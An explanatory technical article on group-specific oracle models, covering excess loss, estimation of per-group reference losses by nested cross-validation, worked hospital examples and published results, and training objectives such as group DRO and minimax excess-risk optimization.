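# Group-specific oracle models: testing whether one model can match the best result for every group

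## The question the test is meant to answer

A group-specific oracle is a machine-learning model that developers train for one group alone, to estimate how well a model could serve that group. Despite the name, the estimate can be wrong. A group is any set of cases or people whose results the developers score separately, such as one hospital's patients, the speakers of one language or users who share a preference. Separate models for every group are costly to run and maintain, so developers often want a joint model that serves all the groups. They can compare the joint model's results for each group with those of that group's oracle.

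An invented example shows why developers might need the test. Two hospitals, A and B, share a model that predicts complications after surgery. Its developers score it by its loss, a measure of average error on patients outside the training data. When both hospitals carry equal weight in training, the loss is 0.30 on A's patients and 0.40 on B's. When the developers raise B's weight, B's loss falls to 0.34 but A's rises to 0.38. When they raise A's weight instead, A's loss falls to 0.24 but B's rises to 0.48.

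Perhaps no joint model can do better, and the developers can only choose which hospital gets the less accurate predictions. Such conflicts are common. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, observe that optimizing a single predictor for one group often makes it worse for others. But the developers may also have made a mistake that no choice of weights will correct. For example, the two hospitals' laboratories might report the same blood test in different units, and the model might have no input showing which laboratory a result came from. This is a misspecification, meaning a fault in the objective, the group weights, the inputs or the training that leaves a group worse off than it has to be.

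The seesaw between A and B fits both explanations. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that a model which minimizes a weighted sum of losses, with every weight above zero, is always an efficient compromise among the available models. Developers who change only the weights therefore move between compromises within the same set-up and learn nothing about set-ups they have not tried.

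### The case in a plane of two losses

Suppose the developers now train one model only on A's patients and another only on B's, and these oracles have losses of 0.22 on A and 0.30 on B. Each joint model is a point whose coordinates are its losses on A and B. The star marks the point that combines the two oracles' losses, each on its own group.

```
loss on B
 0.48 |      1
 0.46 |
 0.44 |
 0.42 |
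 0.40 |               2
 0.38 |
 0.36 |
 0.34 |                           3
 0.32 |
 0.30 |   *
      +----------------------------------
       0.20           0.30           0.40   loss on A

 1 = more weight on A   2 = equal weights
 3 = more weight on B   * = the two oracles
```

A point that is lower and further left is better for both hospitals. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable points from which no group can do better unless another does worse. The three joint models slope down to the right, as points on the frontier do, but they may not be on it, because points that all lie above the frontier can slope the same way.

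The ideal point is the list of every group's best achievable loss. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call it the Utopia point. In the invented case, the star marks the developers' estimate of it. Its two coordinates came from two different models, so there may be no single model that achieves both. If there is one, the frontier shrinks to that point and there is no trade-off between the groups.

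The distance that matters is each group's excess loss, also called regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define it against the best model in a model class, meaning all the models that a given architecture and size can represent. If L_g(f) is the loss of model f on group g, and L_g* is the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach on that group, then

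excess loss of f on g = L_g(f) − L_g*.

Nobody knows L_g* in practice. Developers put a reference in its place, R_g, which is usually the oracle's loss on held-out data, that is, on cases they kept out of training. With the oracles' losses as references, the invented case looks like this:

| Joint model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on A | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
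| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| More weight on B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Raw losses would be a poor guide, because some groups are harder to predict than others. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imagined hospital algorithm that diagnoses 90% of one group of patients correctly and 50% of another. That gap is troubling, but it doesn't show whether any algorithm could do better for the second group with the available scans and tests. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) divided participants in a US health survey into three groups, allowed the model a different block of measurements for each, and estimated achievable losses of 0.323, 0.251 and 0.285. A joint model with a loss of 0.33 on all three would look even-handed, but its loss would be within 0.01 of the estimated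 achievable loss for the first group and about 0.08 above it for the second.

### The four steps

The oracle-matching test is the check whether one joint model comes close to every group's reference at once. It runs as follows.

1. **Train the oracles.** For each group, the developers train a model on that group's data alone and record its held-out loss as the reference R_g.
2. **Fix a tolerance.** They decide how much excess loss, ε, still counts as a match. They do this before the search, since otherwise the tolerance tends to settle wherever the best joint model happens to end up.
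3. **Search for a joint model.** They vary whatever they are free to vary: the weights, the objective, the inputs, the size of the model, the order of training.
4. **Compare group by group.** A joint model f passes if L_g(f) − R_g ≤ ε for every group g.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the model that favours A passes on A but fails on B by a wide margin. The other two models fail on both hospitals. An average over the hospitals would have hidden most of these differences, because the three models have nearly equal mean excess losses of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10.

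Suppose the developers then add a field that names the laboratory, retrain, and get losses of 0.23 on A and 0.31 on B. The excess is 0.01 on each, so the model passes, which shows that a match is possible and that the earlier trade-off between A and B came from a missing input. If they had found no such model, they would have learned less, because their search would have ruled out only the models they tried.

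Each oracle represents the result a group would get if it shared the model with nobody, so it need not be a candidate for use. Han and colleagues build their ideal point the same way, from each group's best result "when optimizing solely for itself". Sharing can only narrow a group's options, because the group could have used any joint model alone. The best model for the group alone is therefore at least as good for that group as any joint model. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) state this result in *To Split or Not to Split* for separate classifiers compared with a shared one, assuming that the developers know the true distribution of the data. The guarantee does not hold with a limited sample. An oracle trained on a small group may overfit, picking up accidents of its few training cases, and its loss is then a poor estimate of what the group could achieve.

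Theorists study a closely related question under the name multi-group learning. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) describes the aim as finding a single predictor that does about as well on each group as the best model for that group. The "oracle" in that title is a subroutine that returns the best-fitting model for whatever data it receives. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses the word for an ideal model that outputs the exact expected outcome given the inputs. A group-specific oracle, by contrast, is a model trained on finite data, so its predictions depend on both how it was trained and the data it was trained on.

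### A frontier depends on what the developers hold fixed

Liang and colleagues define their frontier for a given set of inputs and a set of permitted algorithms, so the frontier can move if either changes. Han and colleagues traced 400 frontiers from US survey data on income, one for each combination of 50 states, two ways of dividing workers into two groups, and four input features. Each frontier is for linear models that use one feature, such as age, so it does not limit how well a model could predict those workers' incomes from everything the survey recorded.

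Group-aware models receive a case's group as an input, often the most important one, while group-blind models do not. Wang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions every group-blind classifier faces a trade-off in accuracy between two groups, and that neither more data nor a different model class removes it. The conditions concern groups that need different answers to the same input. Separate classifiers for each group avoid the trade-off, so a hospital faces it only if it is not allowed to use the group.

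Data and training belong on the list too. Agarwal and Zhang bound how far the worst-group regret of a model trained on n samples can exceed the best available, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A shortfall at one sample size may therefore close at a larger one. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained models first on the tasks with plentiful data and then on a mixture of all tasks. The results improved on the whole trade-off curve that fixed task weights had produced, which showed that the curve was a frontier only for training with constant weights.

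Model size gives the simplest example. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear network in which k tasks share one layer of q units and each task has its own output. If q is at least k, every task can reach its optimal training loss at the same time, and the frontier is a single point. If q is smaller, the layer's limited capacity can force a trade-off between tasks.

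Take two tasks and one shared unit. Picture the optimal predictions for the two tasks as arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other. The shared unit supplies a single direction, at an angle θ from the first arrow, and each task can use only the part of its arrow that lies along that direction. The excess losses are then

- sin²θ on the first task,
- cos²θ on the second.

The two tasks' excess losses always add up to 1, so turning the shared direction toward one task lowers its excess loss and raises the other's by the same amount. Neither reweighting nor better training can change this sum, but adding a second unit brings both excess losses to zero.

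The one-unit network is at a real frontier for an engineer whose device has room for only one unit, but it is misspecified for anyone who can fix it by adding another. Larger networks behave similarly, though less neatly. When Xin and colleagues deepened a model that translates English into French and Chinese, each larger version had a frontier strictly better than that of the smallest.

Model size also affects whether the comparison is fair. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) defines a "cost of coupling" as the largest gap in loss, over all possible data distributions, between the best single classifier and the best set of separate ones. For decision trees of unlimited size the cost is zero, because one tree can sort cases by group and then treat each group separately. When size is limited, two separate classifiers can make no errors on data where any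 single classifier of that size makes many. Two oracles together have twice as many parameters as a joint model the size of one oracle. If the joint model does worse than the oracles, the developers should try a larger one before they conclude that the groups are in conflict.

Statisticians use the word "misspecified" more narrowly. On a common definition, set out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution that generated the data, and well specified otherwise. Under suitable conditions, fitting a misspecified model by maximum likelihood leads to the member of the model class closest to the truth, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true value.

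The narrow and broad senses do not always apply together. A statistician would call a straight line fitted to a curved relationship misspecified, but if that line is the best one for both groups, neither has any excess loss within the class of straight lines. Conversely, a class may contain the true relationship, but the developers may stop training too early and leave one group badly served. The two senses are still linked, because when the class lacks the true relationship, its closest member can depend on how many cases each group contributes. A change in the data mix can then improve the fit for one group and worsen it for another, as at hospitals A and B.

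## What a group's own model measures, and how to estimate it

"The best this group can do" has at least three meanings, which usually give different values for the same hospital. The developers treated the oracles' losses, 0.22 for hospital A and 0.30 for hospital B, as the best each hospital could achieve.

The Bayes risk is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve using the group's inputs. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it over all admissible predictors, with no limit on their size. The Bayes risk is rarely zero, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

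The class optimum, L_g* in the definition of excess loss, is the lowest loss within the model class. It cannot be lower than the Bayes risk, and Jiao and colleagues call the gap between the two the approximation error. The gap can be very large. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the sender's plans from them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing. Decrypting the messages adds no information, so the Bayes risk doesn't change, but the class optimum falls for any model class that can read plain text. Developers do something similar when they compute a more convenient feature from raw data.

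The trained loss is the loss the developers reach with the data and training they have. It is usually above the class optimum, partly because they fit the model to a finite sample (statistical error, as Jiao and colleagues call it) and partly because training may stop short of the best fit (optimization error).

Suppose that hospital B's Bayes risk is 0.24 and its class optimum 0.26. Its oracle's loss then breaks down as

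0.30 = 0.24 (Bayes risk) + 0.02 (limits of the model class) + 0.04 (limited data and training).

More patients or better training could lower the loss towards 0.26, and a richer model class could lower it towards 0.24. To get below 0.24, the hospital would have to record additional information about its patients.

A trained oracle estimates the trained loss. Developers often measure it by cross-validation. They split the cases into folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, repeat until every fold has served as the test, and average the errors. For linear models fitted by least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that this average is a better estimate of the mean error over many training sets from the same population than of the error of the one model at hand. The average therefore describes a training procedure applied to samples of a certain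 size. That suits a reference, which is meant to describe the group rather than one particular oracle.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's loss,

loss with n training cases = α·n^(−β) + δ,

where δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If training finds the best model in the class, δ is the class optimum. For hospital B the curve might be 0.26 + 0.8/√n, which gives 0.30 with 400 patients and 0.28 with 1,600. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is often difficult to estimate, because at practical sample sizes the other term dominates.

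They also fitted such curves to the error rates of models that used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. A developer who stopped at 1,000 records would have mistaken the effect of too little data for a difference between the groups.

*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) points out that an estimate of the Bayes risk would help to distinguish a weak model from a hard task. Chen and colleagues tried several methods on the same census records. A nearest-neighbour method put the lowest possible error rate between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. A method that uses a statistical distance between the two classes gave 0.001 to 0.040 for men and 0.001 to 0.027 for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one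 is wrong. Without further assumptions about the data, no such method guarantees that its estimates converge. Developers therefore usually start from the trained loss and try to correct it.

### Why achievable losses differ between groups

Konti and colleagues define groups by the medical tests that patients have had, and their Proposition 1 shows that this alone can give two groups different class optima. Let groups g and h describe the same population, and let h record every test that g records and some others. If the models for h can ignore the extra tests, then

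L_h* ≤ L_g*.

This holds because any model for g can also be applied to h's patients by ignoring the extra tests. It makes the same predictions for the same kind of patient, so its loss is the same, and the best model for h must do at least as well. Xu and colleagues use a similar condition, which they call "optional ignorance", and note that many models satisfy it because they can ignore an input by setting its weights to zero.

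Konti and colleagues illustrated the effect with artificial patients, all drawn from one population and each belonging to one of three classes. Because they had written the process that generated the data, they could compute the Bayes risk almost exactly. Guessing at random among the classes gives a loss of 1.10. Three groups recorded two tests each and had Bayes risks of 1.01, 0.33 and 0.40, while a group that recorded all four tests had a Bayes risk of 0.15. A loss of 1.01 is therefore the best any model could achieve for the first group, but it would be very poor for the group with all four tests.

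Real data show the same pattern, with some noise. Konti and colleagues predicted breast density in four classes from EMBED, a collection of mammograms. They grouped the exams by which of four imaging views each one included. In a second design, they dropped two groups and gave each remaining group a single view that no other group used.

| EMBED group | Records | Views recorded | Reference with all its views | Reference with one view |
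|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1,158 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| g2 | 187 | 2 | 0.702 | 0.832 |
| g3 | 543 | 1 | 0.767 | 0.756 |
| g4 | 73,040 | 2 | 0.624 | dropped |
| g5 | 65 | 3 | 0.897 | dropped |
| g6 | 53,687 | 4 | 0.587 | 0.765 |

Groups g1 and g3 started with only one view and kept it, and their references changed by about 0.01. The references of g2 and g6, which lost views, rose by 0.13 and 0.18. Group g5 doesn't fit this pattern, because its reference is 0.27 higher than g4's even though its three views include both of g4's. If the two groups came from the same population, g5's class optimum could not be higher than g4's. The populations may differ, but g5 also has only 65 records, and a reference from so few cases may be far above what the group could achieve.

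Besides tests, groups may differ in how predictable their outcomes are and how precise their measurements are. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows for linear regression that noise in the inputs gives groups different losses when their inputs follow different distributions. Neither more data nor a separate model for each group removes this difference. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that when the outcome is noisier in one group than in another, no model can equalize the groups' losses unless it has additional information or makes more errors than the best possible model would. Agarwal and Zhang remove this unavoidable part of the difference from the comparison by subtracting each group's own optimum.

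### From fourteen candidates to one reference

For their health-survey and hospital data, Konti and colleagues estimated each group's optimum by nested cross-validation, which means one cross-validation inside another. They started with 14 candidate models per group:

- a constant predictor, which gives every patient the overall frequency of the disease;
- a joint model with an encoder for each group and shared final layers, trained on all groups with equal weights;
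- twelve simpler models, made up of three architectures (a linear model and two small neural networks), each trained on the group alone or on all groups, and with or without extra weight on the rarer outcome.

The jointly trained candidates make the reference harder to match than a pure oracle's loss. If a hospital gains from other hospitals' data, one of these candidates can have the lowest loss and set a lower reference than a model trained only on the hospital's own patients could.

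The procedure for one group is as follows.

1. **Set a fold aside.** They split the group's training patients into five outer folds with about the same mix of outcomes, and put one fold aside.
2. **Choose a candidate.** They compare the 14 candidates on the remaining four folds, using a second cross-validation with three inner folds, and pick the one with the lowest average loss.
3. **Score it once.** They retrain the chosen candidate on all four folds and compute its loss on the fold they had put aside.
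4. **Repeat and average.** They do the same for each outer fold. The average of the held-out losses is the raw estimate. With 42 inner fits and one final fit per outer fold, this takes 215 fits for each group.
5. **Apply a cap.** If the raw estimate is higher than the constant predictor's held-out loss, they use the constant predictor's loss instead.
6. **Subtract a margin.** They draw 4,000 random resamples of the held-out losses, with replacement, and compute the mean of each. This is a bootstrap, and it shows how far the average might have moved with different patients. The margin is half the width of the interval that holds the middle of these means, 98.75% of them when there are four groups. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

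In one line,

reference = max(min(raw estimate, constant predictor's loss) − margin, 0).

The two layers keep the selection of a model from biasing its estimated loss downward. Suppose 14 candidates all have a true loss of 0.40, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors are independent, the lowest of the 14 estimates will be about 0.366 on average, although no candidate is better than 0.40. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) describe this bias and propose a correction in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) looked for it using random datasets whose features did not differ between the two classes, so any apparent skill had to come from chance and selection. They also tested nested cross-validation as a remedy,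 with an inner loop to tune the model and an outer loop to score it.

As a shortcut for EMBED, Konti and colleagues cross-validated one model trained on the group alone and one trained on all groups, and used the smaller loss as the group's reference, with no margin. Because they used the same folds to choose the model and to measure its loss, these reference losses may be too low, especially for the smallest groups.

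### Which way the reference errs

Proposition 3 of Konti and colleagues states that the raw estimate, before the cap and the margin, is on average no lower than the best loss that any of the candidates could reach with ideal parameters. Each chosen model is scored on a fold of patients that was not used to train or choose it, so its average loss on them equals, in expectation, its true loss on the group. No model can have a true loss below the best that its class allows, so the expected average over the five models cannot be below the best loss among the candidates.

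An uncorrected reference therefore tends to be too easy to match. If the best model in the class has a loss of 0.26 on hospital B but the reference is 0.30, a joint model with a loss of 0.31 would appear to have an excess loss of 0.01, when its real excess is 0.05.

The proposition gives the direction of the error on average but not its size, and a single estimate can still be too low. Its conditions hold only approximately here, because Konti and colleagues balanced the outcomes across the folds. The lower limit also applies to the candidates, not to the joint model's class. If one of the candidates can represent a better predictor than the joint architecture can, the reference loss may be lower than any the joint model could reach.

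The margin works in the opposite direction, but it does not measure the shortfall that Proposition 3 describes. That shortfall comes from having too few patients to train the model, whereas the margin allows for chance in which patients were used to test it. Konti and colleagues call the margin a heuristic correction, and it may not fully cover even this chance variation. In simulations by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 features, ordinary cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the usual formula ignores this. A bootstrap that treats the held-out losses as independent draws may have the same problem.

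If developers use the references only to train the joint model, by lowering the highest excess loss of any group, the harm from errors in the references is limited by how much those errors differ between groups. Let δ_g = R_g − L_g* be the error in group g's reference, and let s be the difference between the largest and smallest of these errors. By Proposition 4 of Konti and colleagues, a model that minimizes the highest excess loss measured against the references has a true highest excess loss at most s above the lowest possible. If every reference is wrong by the same amount, s is zero and the errors do no harm.

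The three joint models for hospitals A and B show why. If the oracles' losses are the true optima, the highest excess loss is 0.18 for the model that favours A, 0.10 for equal weights and 0.16 for the model that favours B, so equal weights are best. Raising both references by 0.05 lowers all three numbers by 0.05, so equal weights remain best. Lowering only B's reference by 0.10 changes the highest excess losses to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.16, so the developers choose the model that favours B. Its true highest excess loss is 0.16, which is 0.06 more than with equal weights. That difference is within the limit of s = 0.10.

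Once developers use the references to judge a match, the level of the errors matters too. The excess they measure is the true excess minus δ_g, so a joint model passes the oracle-matching test whenever

true excess on g ≤ ε + δ_g for every group g.

An error in the reference changes the effective tolerance by the same amount. With a tolerance of 0.02 and references that are all 0.05 too high, a joint model can pass with a true excess of 0.07 on every group. With references that are all 0.05 too low, even a model with no true excess fails. Training would be unaffected in both cases. Developers should therefore test the model against both the raw estimates and the lowered references, and report both outcomes so readers can see whether the result depends on the margin.

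### The estimated references and the Swiss hospital

Konti and colleagues applied the full procedure to two datasets. They used NHANES, the US health survey, to predict cardiovascular disease in groups that differ in how much of the assessment participants completed. Fed-Heart covers heart disease at four hospitals that recorded different subsets of the same clinical features. Each dataset also has a disjoint design, in which no two groups share a feature.

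| Group | Patients | Raw, original features | Margin | Reference | Raw, disjoint features | Margin | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, questionnaire only | 2,666 | 0.310 | 0.031 | 0.279 | 0.357 | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| NHANES, also body measures | 2,648 | 0.272 | 0.029 | 0.242 | 0.281 | 0.030 | 0.251 |
| NHANES, also blood pressure and blood tests | 11,691 | 0.266 | 0.014 | 0.252 | 0.301 | 0.016 | 0.285 |
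| Cleveland | 303 | 0.466 | 0.084 | 0.382 | 0.624 | 0.054 | 0.570 |
| Hungary | 294 | 0.486 | 0.110 | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.107 | 0.349 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.027 |
| VA Long Beach | 200 | 0.567 | 0.146 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.098 | 0.468 |

The hospital rows show averages over five splits of the data. Konti and colleagues set negative references to zero before averaging, so the reference does not always equal the raw estimate minus the margin.

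In the survey's original groups, the raw estimates fall as participants complete more tests, as expected from Proposition 1 if the populations are alike. The margins reverse the order of the last two groups. The group with blood tests is more than four times as large as the group with body measures, so its margin is half as wide and its reference is higher. Hungary's raw estimate fell from 0.486 to 0.457 when the hospital lost features. Removing inputs cannot lower the true optimum, so the drop must be estimation error, and it is well within the margin.

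The Swiss hospital's reference falls from 0.237 to 0.027 in the disjoint design, largely because of the make-up of its patients. Only 8 of the 123 had no heart disease, according to the counts published with the data (Aha, 1988, *Heart Disease Databases*). A model that gives every Swiss patient the same 93.5% risk has a loss of about 0.24, which matches the raw estimate. At the VA hospital, where 51 of 200 patients had no disease, the same kind of model has a loss of about 0.57, which also matches the raw estimate. The selected candidates at these two hospitals therefore did about as well as a prediction based only on how common the disease was. The tests there may carry little information, or they may carry some that only a better model with more patients would have detected.

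The small number of healthy patients also explains the wide margin. After Konti and colleagues held out a fifth of the patients for testing, about 98 remained, of whom about six were healthy. The constant guess has a loss of 0.07 for each patient with the disease and 2.7 for each healthy patient, so the average loss depends heavily on how many healthy patients a resample includes. A rough calculation for the constant guess gives a margin of 0.17, close to the 0.163 that the bootstrap produced with the original features.

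This margin determined which hospital counted as the worst served. In the disjoint design, Konti and colleagues compared five methods, including their own joint model and separate models for each hospital. The joint model's highest excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the other methods. The researchers give the unreliable references of the smallest hospitals as a likely reason. In their published figures, each method's lowest loss at any hospital was between 0.205 and 0.246, and subtracting the Swiss reference of 0.027 gives that method's highest excess loss to within 0.001. So the Swiss hospital had the lowest loss of the four but the highest excess loss. If the raw estimate of 0.237 had been the reference, four of the five methods would have had no excess loss there, and the joint model would have had only 0.009.

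The low reference may also have harmed training. Using the original features, Konti and colleagues trained one joint model to lower the highest excess loss and another by group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which lowers the highest raw loss. The highest excess was 0.276 for the first model and 0.197 for the second. Adding the reference of 0.076 gives Swiss losses of about 0.35 and 0.27, both worse than the constant guess. Because the low reference makes the Swiss excess larger, training to lower the highest excess gives Swiss patients more weight. With so few patients, the extra weight probably led the first model to overfit.

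The margins in NHANES are small, but the references have a different fault. Konti and colleagues trained every model in the comparison with extra weight on participants who had the disease, about one in ten, but scored the references without that weighting. With the original features, their joint model's highest excess loss was 0.280, about as large as the references themselves. The separate models for each group, which serve as the oracles, had an even higher maximum of 0.317. This suggests that the references and the models were based on different objectives. Before judging a joint model, developers can check for this mismatch by training the oracles in the same way as the joint model and seeing whether their excess loss is close to zero.

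## Building the joint model that has to match

A failed oracle-matching test is informative only to the extent that the search for a joint model was thorough. That search depends heavily on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize.

### Three objectives

Let p_g be group g's share of the training cases. Developers who train a joint model f commonly minimize one of the following:

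- the average loss, Σ_g p_g · L_g(f);
- the worst-group loss, max_g L_g(f), which is the objective of group DRO;
- the worst-group excess loss, max_g [L_g(f) − R_g].

With the average loss, a group that supplies 1% of the cases contributes 1% of the objective, so a model can do badly on that group and still score well. Group DRO ignores group sizes but compares groups by raw loss. If one group's outcomes are very hard to predict, that group has the highest loss however the model is trained, and the other groups have little effect on training. The third objective subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable for that group. Konti and colleagues point out that the same subtraction would not change which model has the lowest average loss, because it lowers every model's average by the same amount.

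The test also checks the worst-group excess loss, since a model passes exactly when its highest excess loss is at most ε. If developers could find the true minimum of this objective and it was above ε, they would know that no model in the class passes. They could not conclude this from minimizing either of the other objectives.

### One constant for two groups

An example based on Agarwal and Zhang shows how far apart the objectives can be. In one group the outcome is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model is a single constant c that has to predict both, and the loss is the squared error:

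- loss on the steady group = (c − 0.1)²
- loss on the noisy group = ½c² + ½(1 − c)² = (c − 0.5)² + 0.25

The best constant for the steady group is 0.1, with a loss of zero. The best constant for the noisy group is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 from noise that no constant can remove.

The noisy group has the higher loss for any c below about 0.61, so minimizing the worst-group loss means minimizing that group's loss, which gives c = 0.5. The excess losses are (c − 0.1)² and (c − 0.5)², and minimizing the larger one gives c = 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. Minimizing the average loss gives a c that depends on the group sizes.

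| Objective | Constant | Loss, steady | Loss, noisy | Excess, steady | Excess, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, equal groups | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average loss, 90% of cases noisy | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worst-group excess loss | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. Developers who used group DRO would see an excess loss of 0.16 and might conclude that no constant passes for both groups, although 0.3 does. With a tolerance of 0.02, no constant passes, so the trade-off is real as long as the model has to be a constant.

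Agarwal and Zhang's version allows only two constants, 0.3 and 0.6. The worst-group loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so group DRO selects 0.6. If each group's excess loss is measured against the better of the two constants for that group, the highest excess loss is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. Choosing 0.6 therefore lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but makes the highest excess loss seven times as large.

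*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to linear regression, where each group has its own best set of coefficients. When the inputs vary in the same way in every group, minimizing the average loss gives a weighted mean of these sets. Minimizing the worst-group excess loss instead gives the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them all, which in one dimension is the midpoint, 0.3 in the example. Group DRO returns one group's own coefficients whenever that group's unavoidable loss is at least as high as the loss those coefficients give every other group. In the example, the noisy group's unavoidable loss of 0.25 is higher than the loss of 0.16 that its coefficient gives the other group, so group DRO returns the noisy group's 0.5.

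Mo and colleagues also predicted how long transplanted kidneys would last, using 41,799 patients from 100 transplant centres. On the original data, the highest excess loss at any centre was similar across the methods they compared, and slightly lower for the method that minimizes average loss. When they added random noise to the outcomes at one centre, the highest excess loss rose fastest for group DRO. Unequal noise can therefore hurt group DRO, but it had little effect until the centres differed more in noise than they did in the original records.

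Minimizing the highest excess loss can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, which looks like this with numbers filled in:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Excess on group 1 | Excess on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The second model has the lowest maximum, by 0.01, but most people would prefer the third, which group DRO also selects. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise when the groups' best models differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. Developers can guard against them by checking every group's excess loss when several models have nearly the same maximum.

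### How the weights change during training

Developers usually handle the maximum through group weights λ_g that add up to 1. They alternate between two steps. They improve the model on the weighted loss Σ_g λ_g · L_g(f), and then they update each weight,

λ_g ← λ_g · exp(γ · (L_g(f) − R_g)),

and divide all the weights by their sum. The step size γ controls how quickly the weights move. Setting every reference to zero turns this procedure into group DRO.

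With equal weights, the best constant in the two-group example is 0.3. Both excess losses are 0.04, so the weights stay equal and the constant stays at 0.3. Under group DRO, the losses are 0.04 and 0.29. If γ is 2, the noisy group's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the constant moves to 0.35. After another round, the weight is 0.72 and the constant is 0.39. The noisy group's loss always stays higher, so its weight approaches 1 and the constant approaches 0.5.

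Agarwal and Zhang refit the model completely in every round, while Konti and colleagues take small gradient steps on batches of patients. A group's loss on one batch is erratic, so Konti and colleagues keep a running average of it and update the weights only periodically. For their medical datasets, they tried several step sizes and kept the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation patients. This rule compares raw losses, so developers who want to know whether a match exists would do better to choose the settings that give the lowest worst-group excess loss.

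Agarwal and Zhang prove that if some model in the class has a low excess loss on every group, then with enough data the model that minimizes the highest excess loss across groups will also have a low excess loss on every group. The corresponding guarantee for group DRO suits the test less well because it limits each group's loss only by the lowest achievable worst-group loss, which a noisy group can make very high.

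They also show that minimizing a weighted average of the losses, with some fixed weights, gives the same solution, at least if the developers may choose at random among several fitted models. In the two-group example, both weights are one half. Excess-loss training thus finds suitable weights automatically but has the same limits as any other reweighting.

### Training the oracles and the joint model together

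Agarwal and Zhang's method is slow on large datasets because it needs a complete refit in every round and about n² rounds for n cases. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid the refits by training one model per group alongside the joint model. In each round they draw one case from every group and use it to update both that group's model and the joint model. For the weight update, they estimate the group's excess loss as the difference between the two models' losses on that case.

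Early in training these estimates are poor, because the groups' own models are still poor. Zhang and colleagues prove that, despite this error, the gap between the joint model's highest excess loss and the lowest possible one falls roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Gu and Xu (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, reach a similar rate using loss values instead of gradients. For a fixed dataset, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) proposes estimating each group's lowest training loss first, then running a faster version of group DRO on each group's loss minus that estimate. The proofs by Zhang and colleagues and by Gu and Xu require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which ensures that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally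 best. Linear models usually satisfy this condition, but neural networks do not.

Training an additional model for every group takes a lot of compute when there are many groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this by using a single reference model for all groups, such as the one that minimizes the average loss. Konti and colleagues note that DoReMi, a method for choosing the data mix of a language model, also measures excess loss against one reference model. This shortcut is risky for the oracle-matching test. If the reference model fits a small group poorly, its high loss becomes the reference for that group, and a joint model that fits the group just as poorly will appear to have no excess loss.

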